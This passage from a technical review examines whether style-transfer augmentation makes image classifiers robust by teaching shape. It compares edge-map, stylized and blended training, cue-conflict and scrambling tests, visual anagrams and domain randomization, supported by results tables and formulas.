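| E-SIN | Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.55 |
| SE+IN | Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 78.96 |

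The decisions are for the 100 cue-conflict images whose shape and texture both belong to the 20 classes. The last column is mean corruption accuracy, averaged over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and all five severity levels. Higher is better, unlike with corruption error.

### Shape decisions without robustness

Training on edge maps raised the number of shape decisions from 11 to 46 and slightly lowered accuracy on degraded photographs. The network trained on blended images was the most robust of the six but made only 22 shape decisions. A large increase in shape decisions is therefore neither enough to make a network more robust nor necessary for it.

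Style explains the results better than shape bias does. Putting painting styles on the edge maps raised robustness by almost ten points. Blending the photograph back in added another seven, even though it restored some of the texture and cut the number of shape decisions by more than half. Blending without style helped only a little. In a different network, DenseNet-121, averaging photographs with plain edge maps gave 65.0% accuracy on degraded photographs, compared with 62.7% for ordinary training and 79.0% for the stylized version of the blend. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from varied styles on images that still look fairly natural, and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

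The paper's claim that the edge network has a stronger shape bias than the SIN network depends on how shape bias is calculated. The edge network made more shape decisions (46 to 34), but it also made more texture decisions (15 to 2). Shape bias is usually measured as the share of shape decisions among those that name either the shape or the texture class. By that measure, it is 94% for the SIN network and 75% for the edge network. The main result still holds, because the edge network has a far higher shape bias than the photograph network (75% to 22%) and is no more robust. The blended network has a lower shape bias (63%) than the SIN and edge networks but is more robust than either.

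The edge network also had help from style randomization during its training on photographs. This method replaces the mean and standard deviation of each channel inside the network with random numbers, much as AdaIN replaces them with values from a painting. The photograph network in the table was evidently trained without it. When none of the networks used style randomization, the edge network made 155 shape decisions on a larger set of 400 images, slightly more than the SIN network's 144 and far more than the photograph network's 63.

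For its second test of shape bias, the team cut photographs into an 8×8 grid of patches and shuffled them. The edge network's accuracy fell to 11.18%, the SIN network's to 18.48% and the photograph network's to 31.21%, which suggests that the edge network depends most on shape. But its low score could also come from the false edges that shuffling creates where patches meet, which may confuse a network trained on edge maps more than the others.

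The pattern held in larger experiments. With 200 classes, E-SIN made 337 shape decisions out of 880 and reached 47.7% on degraded photographs, while SIN made 273 and reached 52.4%. In a ResNet-50 with 20 classes, the edge network scored 52.2% on degraded photographs, below the 58% of ordinary training. The blended images matched SIN or came slightly behind it in these further tests, so their small lead in the table isn't a general result. The edge network's lead in shape decisions wasn't consistent either, since it made fewer than the SIN network in MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, and in a ResNet-18 with a different kind of normalization.

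The paintings also mattered little. When the team took styles from other training photographs instead of paintings, the network did nearly as well on noise and frost. The evidence is a set of accuracy curves without a table, so the exact difference is unclear. But the result fits the explanation that networks benefit from variety, wherever the styles come from.

### Some corruptions damage outlines

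Edge maps might be a poor way to teach shape, since a network that learns from thin, crisp lines could fail when those lines soften. In that case the experiment would be evidence against only one kind of shape feature, and a better kind might still help.

Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found differences of this sort between corruptions. They trained one ResNet-50 on photographs mixed with edge maps and similar images, and another on photographs mixed with shuffled patches. The shape-trained network was more accurate on average, 45.6% to 41.3%, and its lead was largest on frost, snow and fog. The patch-trained network was ahead on elastic distortion, 60.5% to 56.6%, and on all four kinds of blur, although its lead on one of them was only 0.3 points. Elastic distortion bends outlines and blur smears them, while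 much of the local surface pattern survives. (Shuffled patches contain pieces of outline too, so the second network had not learned from texture alone.)

An experiment with event cameras produced similarly mixed results. These cameras record only changes in brightness, so they capture mostly edges. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs while pushing its predictions towards those of a second network, which had learned from event-camera recordings of the same pictures. This raised the ResNet's shape bias substantially. Compared with an ordinary network, it kept more of its accuracy under heavy JPEG compression but less under heavy pixelation, which breaks outlines into blocks.

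Shape is also more useful for some objects than for others. Qiu and colleagues built a training set with 64 classes of animals and 64 of artefacts, then trained networks on shape images alone or on shuffled patches alone. On undamaged test images, the shape-trained networks reached 69% for animals and 71% for artefacts, and the patch-trained networks reached 74% and 62%. When the test images were degraded, the shape-trained networks' lead on artefacts grew, to 34% against 19%, while the patch-trained networks kept a small lead on animals, 28% to 25%. Texture helps distinguish a horse from a zebra because their outlines are nearly the same, whereas shape helps distinguish a table from a chair because both can be made from the same wood. ImageNet has many animal classes, so texture is useful to a network trained on it.

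### The features were already there

The two-cue example in the previous section showed that a network's shape bias can change completely through reweighting alone. Mummadi and colleagues came close to testing this in a real network. They took the network trained on photographs, froze all its filters and adjusted only its normalization layers, which rescale the channels between one layer and the next. For a channel with value $x$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, such a layer computes

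$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are two numbers that the network learns for each channel. The formula has the same form as AdaIN, except that training sets the two numbers instead of a painting. Raising $\gamma$ makes a channel count for more in later layers, and lowering it makes the channel count for less.

The team retuned these numbers on stylized photographs. Accuracy on stylized validation images rose from 42% to 68%, and the number of shape decisions rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. A network trained in full on stylized photographs made 144 shape decisions, so retuning produced more than four-fifths of the increase from full training without changing any filters. The number of texture decisions fell from 39 to 13 out of 100.

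Retuning the normalization layers on blurred images also raised accuracy on blurred images, from 42.96% to 77.3%. This isn't a fair test of robustness, because the network was trained on the same corruption it was tested on. The team used it only to find out what the existing filters could do. They conclude that ordinary networks already have shape features and robust features but give them little weight.

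"Already have" may be slightly too strong, because rescaling the channels in every layer changes the inputs of every later layer, which lets the network combine old features into new ones. But there is independent evidence that ordinary networks represent shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith froze two networks trained on photographs and fitted linear classifiers to their internal activity to identify the shape or the texture of cue-conflict images. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6%. In ResNet-50 the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Guessing would give 6.25%. Both networks' final answers match the texture more often than the shape, and some of the shape information disappears in the last steps before the output.

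If ordinary training already provides most of the features, style augmentation may not need to teach the network much about shape. It mainly needs to stop the network from favouring texture. These experiments don't show whether the existing "shape" features describe whole objects or pieces of outline.

### An edge map is also a drawing

Mummadi and colleagues report robustness figures only for degraded photographs, and those results may not hold for renditions. Edge training would also be hard to test on renditions, because edge maps look like sketches. If a network trained on edge maps did better on ImageNet-Sketch, it might have learned to use shape, or the gain might come from training on thousands of pictures that look like the test images.

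The closest the team came to such a test was to run their networks on edge maps of the validation photographs. The photograph network got 18.5% right and the edge network 77.9%, but the edge network's score means little because the same edge detector made its training images and the test images. The SIN network's score of 48.6% is more interesting, because it had never trained on an edge map and its colourful training images look nothing like one. Its 30-point gain over the photograph network is easier to explain by its learning to ignore texture or learning to recognise shape than by a resemblance between its training images and edge maps.

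In *Learning More by Seeing Less*, Li, Liu and Lee (2025) show how much resemblance alone can achieve. They converted STL-10, a small ten-class dataset, into line drawings and trained a ResNet-18 on photographs, drawings, or one after the other.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on line drawings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 68.79 | 16.67 |
| Line drawings only | 10.67 | 62.62 |
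| Line drawings, then photographs | 73.58 | 29.53 |
| Photographs, then line drawings | 13.43 | 66.92 |

The network trained only on drawings had to use lines, since the drawings contain nothing else. It recognised most of the drawings but did barely better than guessing on photographs of the same ten classes. It had learned to recognise outlines only when they appear as lines on a blank background. High accuracy on drawings after training on drawings is therefore weak evidence that a network can recognise shape in general.

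The third row is harder to interpret. Pretraining on drawings added almost five points on photographs, a gain that resemblance to the test images cannot explain. Li and colleagues attribute it to structural features. The extra round of training may also have helped, though pretraining on photographs restyled after Matisse, Mondrian or Picasso gave smaller benefits.

Edge images don't always raise shape bias either. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports that adding contour images to the full ImageNet training set had little or no effect on shape bias. Contours broken into dots or short line segments raised it above the level of a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Perhaps a network trained on photographs and contours together can treat them as two kinds of input and keep using texture in the photographs. Mummadi and colleagues made this harder by training on edge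 maps first and then freezing the first layer.

The event-camera method avoids the problem of resemblance because the network that Kihara and colleagues tested was trained only on photographs. Only the outputs it learned to imitate came from edges. Its shape bias still rose, so a network can acquire one without training on images that look like drawings. However, its ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%.

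### Better sketch recognition without style transfer

Hermann and colleagues tested on real sketches and used no style transfer. They trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with randomly distorted colours, then added blur and noise. The usual training crop may keep as little as 8% of a photograph, which often leaves a patch of fur and no outline, so they also raised the minimum to 64%. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

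| Training | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + larger crops | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + altering more of the images | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + longer training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

Accuracy on sketches rose by about eight points, and colour distortion alone accounts for 5.7 of them. The sketches are black and white, so a network that depends less on colour has an advantage, however it uses shape. Colour matters even without a change of style, since Kihara and colleagues' baseline ResNet-34 lost 11.5 points when they converted the ImageNet validation photographs to grey.

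After the colour distortion step, shape bias climbed from 25.8% to 62.2%, but accuracy on sketches rose by only 2.4 points, and not at all in the last two rows. This could be read more favourably, because accuracy on photographs fell by nearly six points over the same steps, so accuracy on sketches improved relative to accuracy on photographs. Whether shape bias predicts accuracy on renditions may therefore depend on whether the comparison accounts for accuracy on photographs.

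### Shape bias and renditions across 48 networks

Gavrikov and Keuper provide enough data to check this. Of their 48 networks, 15 come from a series of adversarial-training experiments and 33 were trained in other ways. For each group, they calculated the Spearman correlation between shape bias and several accuracy measures. This correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The "Concepts" average includes accuracy on stylized photographs as well as on the two sets of renditions.

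| Accuracy on | All 48 networks | 15 adversarial | 33 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | −0.76 | −0.98 | −0.60 |
| Degraded and unusually hard photographs | −0.53 | −0.91 | Not significant |
| "Concepts" | Not significant | Not significant | 0.41 |

The only positive correlation is the 0.41 in the last row, and it depends on the stylized photographs. Recalculating from the per-network scores in the paper's supplement reproduces the 0.41 for the three test sets together, but gives only 0.15 for ImageNet-R alone and 0.08 for ImageNet-Sketch alone. With 33 networks, neither is distinguishable from zero, so the 0.41 offers little support for a link with real renditions.

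Controlling for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet reverses that conclusion. Networks with a higher shape bias tend to be worse on photographs, which usually means they are worse on everything. In the same data, with the ranking on ordinary ImageNet held constant, the partial correlation between shape bias and accuracy is about 0.75 for ImageNet-R and about 0.65 for ImageNet-Sketch. Among networks that are equally good at photographs, those with more shape bias therefore tend to recognise more renditions. This does not show that shape bias is the cause, because many of the 33 networks were trained with strong augmentation, which can raise both shape bias and accuracy on renditions.

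The exceptions suggest that the kind of augmentation matters more than the shape bias it produces. Two of the networks have practically the same accuracy on photographs (74.6%) and almost the same shape bias. One was trained on both stylized and ordinary photographs, and the other used MoCo v3, which learns by matching altered versions of the same image before training on labels.

| Network | Shape bias | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
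|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.21 | 36.16 | 24.09 |
| MoCo v3, longest training | 0.33 | 37.05 | 25.51 |
| SIN and ImageNet together | 0.35 | 41.55 | 29.70 |
| SIN only | 0.81 | 40.17 | 30.09 |
| Shape-ResNet | 0.20 | 38.93 | 26.92 |
| Improved general recipe (timm B1K) | 0.19 | 43.04 | 31.22 |

The network trained on stylized images scores more than four points higher than MoCo v3 on both sets of renditions. Training only on stylized images more than doubles the shape bias again, to 0.81, but hardly changes the scores on renditions, although that network's much lower accuracy on photographs probably limits those scores.

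Shape-ResNet is the most informative exception. Its shape bias here is 0.20, slightly below that of the ordinary network, so its final fine-tuning on photographs restored the texture bias. Yet it beats the ordinary network by almost three points on each set of renditions, about half the gain that joint training had produced. Shape bias cannot explain this remaining gain, because Shape-ResNet's is no higher than the ordinary network's. As with Shape-ResNet's accuracy on photographs, the cause may be extra features learned from the stylized images or simply longer training.

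The network in the last row was trained with ordinary training improvements and no style transfer, using a recipe from timm, a widely used software library. Its shape bias is slightly lower than the ordinary network's, but it is more accurate on both sets of renditions than any of the three networks trained on stylized images.

Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) found a similar pattern with a wider set of augmentations. In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, they trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations in turn. Networks with more shape bias usually did better on a group of style tests, which included sketches and silhouettes, and worse on noise and blur. The style tests also included the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias, so the link between shape bias and style accuracy is partly built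 in. Shifting the photographs sideways was one of the more useful augmentations for style, raising average accuracy on the style tests from 28.92% to 33.19%, even though it doesn't alter texture or make images look like sketches. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also rose by about three points, which probably explains much of the gain.

### Do the paintings give an unfair advantage?

Qiu and colleagues also compared augmentations on renditions, using their 128 classes of animals and artefacts. Their own method, STAR, uses no styles from artwork. It gives one network three sets of output layers, one trained on images with altered colours, one on shifted, sheared or rotated images, and one on both kinds. Another component weights the three sets for each picture.

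| Training | Ordinary photographs (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 28.9 | 25.0 |
| AugMix | 85.5 | 36.3 | 36.4 |
| STAR | 85.5 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Stylized images | 84.1 | 38.4 | 43.4 |

Stylized training ranked first on both sets of renditions, with no real loss on photographs. Qiu and colleagues say this "might be slightly unfair", because the styles of the paintings it uses coincide with those in the test sets. This is the coverage explanation, and it would account for the ranking.

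The individual scores fit the coverage explanation less well. ImageNet-R includes many paintings, so borrowed painting styles should help most there, but STAR comes within 0.2 points of the stylized images without using any. AugMix, which only chains simple image operations, achieves more than three-quarters of the gain. The stylized images lead clearly, by five points, on black-and-white sketches, which most paintings don't resemble. Coverage could still explain this if the collection contains enough drawings, or if style transfer sharpens outlines until they look like pencil lines. Styles taken from other photographs would make a good control, since they contain no artwork. Mummadi and colleagues showed that such styles work nearly as well as paintings against noise and frost, but did not test them on renditions.

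## Tests of whether networks use the whole shape of an object

A network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as a cat has followed the outline instead of the texture, but it may have used very little of the outline. Style transfer leaves the pointed ears in place, and they may be enough to pick "cat" from 16 categories. The shape bias score can't distinguish that network from one that also uses the back, legs and tail and how they fit together.

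### Three objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert and colleagues doubt that the cue-conflict images properly measure even texture. They first object that the texture cue also includes colour and pieces of shape. In one image, a boat takes its texture from chairs, and parts of the chairs' outlines survive the transfer. A network that classifies the image as "chair" may have used those partial outlines.

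They also point out that the texture covers the background, whereas the shape appears only once. Convolutional networks add up evidence from all positions in an image, so texture contributes more evidence. Their last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

Experiments support the objection about the background. In their review *Shape-selective processing in deep networks* (2023), Jarvers and Neumann describe a test in which networks matched a cue-conflict image to another image with either the same shape or the same texture. Most networks matched by texture, but all of them matched by shape once the experimenters masked the background texture. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, found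 a similar effect on classification in 86 networks. Masking the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized images raises it on the standard test. Measured shape bias can therefore rise a lot without any change to the network.

The objection about icons is harder to assess because Burgert and colleagues' own experiment, which used written class names, had no conflicting images. It therefore can't show how much the icons mattered.

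### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 broad categories and measured how much accuracy remained. To suppress global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To suppress local shape, they used a 6×6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges. They removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people saw the same images, each for a fifth of a second.

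The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

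A standard ResNet-50 keeps about 80% of its accuracy when the texture is smoothed, which suggests that it doesn't recognise objects mainly by texture. It keeps only 28% after the 6×6 shuffle, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mostly on local shape.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, however, because the shuffle does more damage than the filter. By the team's measures, the filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while a 6×6 shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape information. The team acknowledges that its methods weaken a cue without removing it. The photographs were also easy, mostly chosen because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average accuracy was only 62% of the original after texture smoothing, and 24% after local shape was suppressed. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of classes, with corn, zebra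 and stone wall among the exceptions.

Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, the team drew the same grid lines on unshuffled photographs. With an 8×8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 54.0%, while shuffling reduced it to 6.9%, so false edges explain a good part of the damage but not all of it. The modern ResNet-50 may have an advantage because its training included images with erased or swapped rectangles, which look somewhat like shuffled ones. The scoring rule matters less. The team counted an answer only when the network gave it a probability above 0.5, and accepting the network's top answer instead raised the standard network's 6×6 result from 27.6% to 36.1% without changing the overall pattern.

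People kept 96.5% of their accuracy on the 3×3 shuffle, the condition most relevant to whole-shape processing. They can evidently recognise a dog from a few large pieces in the wrong places, even though they are sensitive to arrangement in other tests. A network that scores well on this condition can recognise objects without the correct arrangement, but it may still use the arrangement when it is available.

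The study included no network trained on stylized images, so it is only indirect evidence about style augmentation. If ordinary networks already depend heavily on pieces of outline, a network that can no longer rely on texture can use those pieces without learning how they fit together.

### Silhouettes with misplaced parts

Silhouettes have no texture inside them, which makes it easier to vary local and global shape separately. Baker, Lu and colleagues did this in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). They cut up some silhouettes and rearranged the parts, which preserved most of the local curves. They gave others a saw-tooth edge, which disrupted the local curves but preserved the overall form. People did well on the saw-tooth silhouettes and badly on the rearranged ones, while AlexNet and VGG-19 did better on the rearranged ones. The researchers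 concluded that such networks encode short edges and how neighbouring edges relate, but don't appear to represent global shape at all.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, made a subtler change. As Jarvers and Neumann describe it, they cut each silhouette in half across the middle, flipped one half from left to right and rejoined the halves. A bear treated this way still has a bear's head and legs, but they face in opposite directions. People recognised fewer of these "Frankenstein" silhouettes than of the originals, but the networks, including a ResNet trained on Stylized-ImageNet, recognised both equally well.

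Silhouettes are unlike the images used to train any of these networks, including stylized images. Jarvers and Neumann note that a network might use global shape in photographs but still rely on local cues in silhouettes. Doshi and colleagues add that flipping half of a symmetrical object changes nothing, which makes the test less sensitive. Jarvers and Neumann found no global integration in purely feed-forward networks. They found weak sensitivity to global shape in the middle layers of networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer, but the later layers discarded this information, so it had little influence on the final answer. ResNet-50 also has residual connections.

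The review also describes a small-scale experiment that resembles style augmentation. Baker and colleagues (2020) took networks trained on ImageNet and retrained them to distinguish plain circles from plain squares. The networks then classified a circle made of tiny corners as a square. When the researchers varied the small elements during training, using crosses, tildes and thick lines, the networks gave the right answer and seemed to have learned global shape. But they treated broken-up circles and squares like intact ones, and their answers were close to random when the outline was made of randomly oriented line segments. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks were still using local cues, though larger ones, such as whether the direction of the outline stays constant or changes gradually.

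Varying the small elements had made them uninformative, so the networks learned to use the next larger feature that worked. Training on stylized images could have the same effect, since stylization makes fine texture uninformative but leaves eyes, ears and wheels intact.

### Finding the intact photograph

Wen and colleagues used photographs instead of silhouettes. They made two scrambled versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs, and a network or person had to pick the odd one out of the three images. To scramble a photograph, a program starts from random noise and adjusts it until its statistics inside a VGG network match those of the photograph. If $A_i(p)$ is the response of channel $i$ at position $p$, the statistics are

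$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} A_i(p)\,A_j(p)$$

The sum runs over all positions, so it records which patterns occur together but not where. A scrambled image of an owl still contains the feathers and eyes, but they are scattered.

A network's answer is the image whose final-layer features differ most, on average, from those of the other two. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and people were right 85.5% of the time. The network trained only on stylized images did worse than the ordinary one, as noted earlier. That comparison may be unfair to it, because its later training contained no ordinary photographs.

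Wen and colleagues also trained networks on photographs and stylized images together, which avoids this problem. Another network learned from photographs and scrambled images, with the scrambled version of each class labeled as a separate class, so it had to learn to tell the two versions apart.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Photographs (%) | Stylized photographs (%) | Odd one out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
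| Photographs only | 76.1 | 26.1 | 69.4 |
| With stylized images | 78.1 | 52.2 | 73.3 |
| With scrambled images | 77.7 | 24.9 | 98.6 |
| With both | 77.8 | 52.2 | 98.7 |

Training on stylized images doubled accuracy on stylized photographs but raised the odd-one-out score by only 3.9 points. Some of that rise may have another cause, because the photographs-only network came pretrained from a software library and the team trained the others differently. Training on scrambled images raised the odd-one-out score to almost 100% but did not improve accuracy on stylized photographs. At least in these networks, recognizing objects in new styles and detecting a broken structure are separate abilities.

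The third network may have scored 98.6% by recognising traces of the scrambling program, because it had trained on images from a shorter run of the same program. Its score therefore doesn't prove that it uses the whole shape of objects. Scores on cases that a network wasn't trained for need similar caution. A masked autoencoder, a vision transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, scored 93.7%, better than people. It may be very sensitive to structure, or better than people at spotting synthetic images.

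The team also mapped which pixels most influenced the networks' outputs. In pictures of an owl, the network trained with stylized images depended mostly on one eye, even when the style changed. The network trained on scrambled images responded to most of the owl. The maps cover only a few images, but they are consistent with the scores. An eye is still recognisable after almost any restyling, so it is a good feature for a network that can't rely on texture.

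### One set of pieces, two animals

The 2025 study by Doshi and colleagues uses visual anagrams, pairs of images made from the same 16 square tiles. In one pair, for example, the tiles show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other, so the correct answer depends on how the tiles are arranged.

A diffusion model makes them. Such a model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by a text description. For an anagram, the model looks at the noisy picture $z$ in two ways at every step. It estimates the noise to remove if the picture is to become a wolf, then rearranges the tiles and estimates the noise to remove if the result is to become an elephant. If $\Pi$ is the rearrangement and $\Pi^{-1}$ reverses it, the combined estimate is

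$$\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z, \text{wolf}) + \Pi^{-1}\epsilon_\theta(\Pi z, \text{elephant})$$

Each step therefore moves the tiles towards both animals at once. The final set has 72 pairs from nine animal categories. A network earns a point only if it names both animals in a pair correctly, and its configural shape score is

$$\mathrm{CSS} = \frac{\text{pairs with both images correct}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

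A network that looks only at which tiles are present, and ignores their positions, must give the same answer twice. It can get one animal right but never both. Because the test requires both answers to be right, the network scores zero however well it recognises fur or ears. Random guessing would score 1 in 81, or about 1.2%.

The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.67%, or 12 of 72 pairs. A supervised vision transformer, trained on labelled images, scored 23.61%. SigLIP, a vision transformer that learns from captioned images as CLIP does, scored 77.78%, although its ImageNet accuracy is slightly lower than the supervised transformer's. The best models came close to human performance. Each pair is worth 1.4 points, so small differences between networks mean little, but SigLIP's lead of 39 pairs over the supervised transformer is large.

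A network might find the answer from features that form where two tiles meet, without using the whole object. To check this, the team tested BagNets, which use only small patches of an image, and the BagNets solved between one and four pairs. This rules out very small features at the seams but not larger ones, such as a head that spreads over four tiles. A high score therefore shows that a network combines information across tiles, but not that it uses the entire animal.

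Across the 86 networks, the configural shape score had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The link is weaker still when a training method raises shape bias. Networks trained on stylized images had a much higher shape bias than their ordinary counterparts but scored little or no higher on configural shape. Stronger adversarial training and a method that keeps only the most active units in each layer also raised shape bias, but each brought at most a modest gain on the anagrams.

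The test images are themselves renditions, generated from text descriptions of paintings in black paint on a grey background. This makes it more surprising that networks with stylized training solved hardly any more pairs than ordinary networks, since they had already trained on painted surfaces. The painted style also complicates the comparison with the best models. An ordinary ResNet-50 may fail on some pairs because it recognises painted animals poorly, while a model trained on captioned images from the web probably had many paintings in its training data.

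A second analysis reduces this worry. It compares only painted images with one another, so familiarity with paintings can't easily explain its results. The team measured how similar a network's internal responses were for two images with the same tiles but different animals, and for two images that differed in both. In the final layers of EVA-CLIP, another model trained with captions, sharing the same tiles made no difference to this similarity. In ResNet-50, the responses to images with the same tiles remained more alike from the first layer to the last.

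### Whole shapes in current models

Some neural networks do use whole shapes. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision transformers that learn without labels or from captions are strongly sensitive to arrangement. Supervised convolutional networks and supervised transformers fail the test, even when they are equally accurate on ordinary images.

The transformer design is therefore not enough to make a network use the whole shape, although it lets distant parts of an image influence each other from the first layer. Wen and colleagues' odd-one-out test supports this: a supervised transformer scored 54.8%, well below the ordinary ResNet-50, while the masked autoencoder with the same design scored 93.7%. They also trained a small network to predict each patch's position in the image from the transformer's internal response to that patch. This became much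 harder in the deeper layers of the supervised transformer, but the masked autoencoder kept the positions. The 2026 study also finds that positions remain intact into the deeper layers of models that do well on anagrams.

The 2025 study tested whether these models need long-range connections by changing which patches could exchange information in DINOv2, a transformer that learns from unlabelled images and solves 61.11% of the anagram pairs. The score collapsed when each patch in a middle layer was limited to its closest neighbours, but hardly changed when each was limited to distant patches. The supervised transformer depended less on distant patches.

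Across the 86 networks, the configural shape score correlated more strongly than shape bias with robustness to noise (0.81 compared with 0.62) and with a measure of how far a network relies on the object and not its background (0.76 compared with 0.32). The study did not compare the score with accuracy on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch, so it does not show whether networks that use whole shapes recognise more renditions.

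### What follows for style augmentation

The most direct numerical comparison comes from Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*. They reasoned that a good representation of shape should change little when an object moves, turns or changes size, and a lot when its parts are shuffled. If $T$ is the similarity between a network's responses to the original and the altered photograph, their index is

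$$\text{index} = \frac{T_{\text{shift}} + T_{\text{rotation}} + T_{\text{scale}}}{3} - T_{\text{shuffle}}$$

A perfect score on the index is 1. Training on stylized images, which nearly quadruples a ResNet-50's shape bias, raised the index only from 0.2419 to 0.2497. The index partly measures tolerance to rotation, which a network could lack for reasons unrelated to shape. Even so, a network that had switched from using texture to using whole objects should have become much less tolerant of shuffling, which should have raised the index by more than 0.008.

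The tests have different weaknesses. The silhouettes are unlike any training images, a network may do well on the odd-one-out test by spotting synthetic pictures, and the anagrams require some skill with paintings. Stylized training brought little or no improvement on any of them, so a shared flaw is an unlikely explanation. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues were right that their network no longer relied on texture when it conflicted with shape, but their phrase "shape-based representation" is misleading if it means a representation of whole objects.

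This conclusion applies mainly to convolutional networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet. It may not extend to other kinds of augmentation, or to stylized training of a model such as DINOv2, which already uses the arrangement of parts. It also doesn't settle whether stylized training helps with sketches and paintings because the network learns to ignore texture or because the training images cover similar styles, since neither requires the network to use whole shapes. Random textures and random filters help separate these explanations because they disrupt texture without borrowing styles from artwork.

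## Random textures and random convolutions

Robotics researchers trained networks on random textures before Stylized-ImageNet existed. Labelled pictures are easy to produce in a simulator, but they look artificial, and networks trained on them often fail on camera images. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem by making the simulated scenes more varied instead of more realistic.

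### Random textures in a simulator

The network had to locate an object on a table from a single image. For every training image, the simulator gave each surface a random plain colour, a gradient between two colours or a chequered pattern. It also varied the lighting, the camera position and the number of other objects on the table. The network could not learn to find the object by its colour, because the colour kept changing.

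The team trained a separate network for each of eight simple solids, such as a cone and a cube, and tested them on 480 webcam images. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Two of the networks then guided a robot arm, which picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Networks that had never trained on a real image did nearly as well as those that started from ImageNet weights, when they had enough simulated images.

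The reasoning behind the method was close to what this debate now calls coverage. The team hoped that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would appear to the network as "just another variation". Real scenes were supposed to fall within the range of the training images, even though no single image, such as one of a chequered table in a chequered room, looked much like a real laboratory. With 10,000 training images, the error grew considerably when the simulator used fewer than 1,000 different textures.

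The same procedure can also be described as training for texture invariance. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes an image as $o(x,e)$, where $x$ is what matters for the task, such as the object's position, and $e$ is what doesn't, such as its texture. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_e\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y|x,e}\big[\,l(o(x,e),\,y)\,\big]$$

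where $y$ is the correct answer and $l$ penalises wrong ones. If $y$ doesn't depend on $e$, the network has a reason to ignore $e$. The formula guarantees nothing about textures outside the training range, though, which is why the two descriptions are hard to separate in practice.

A recent driving experiment helps to separate them. Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, trained networks to label every pixel in street scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, then tested them on three sets of real street photographs. They restyled the game images with paintings, other game images or the real street photographs. Paintings worked better than the street photographs, which should have been the best source of styles if resemblance to the test images were the main cause of the gains.

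This is probably because the 10,000 paintings vary far more than street photographs do. Using 10,000 paintings instead of 15 helped more than restyling each image several times with the same 15. Whether the paintings had simple or busy textures made almost no difference.

For one network based on ResNet-50, much of the benefit also came from colour. Random changes of colour and contrast raised the segmentation score from 31.46 to 37.89, and the full recipe, which also uses paintings, raised it to 40.68. The paintings mattered more in a transformer, where the colour and contrast changes raised the score from 35.14 to 36.45 and the full recipe raised it to 40.00.

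### How a random convolution works

*Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* uses random convolutions to apply the same idea to photographs, where no simulator can repaint the objects.

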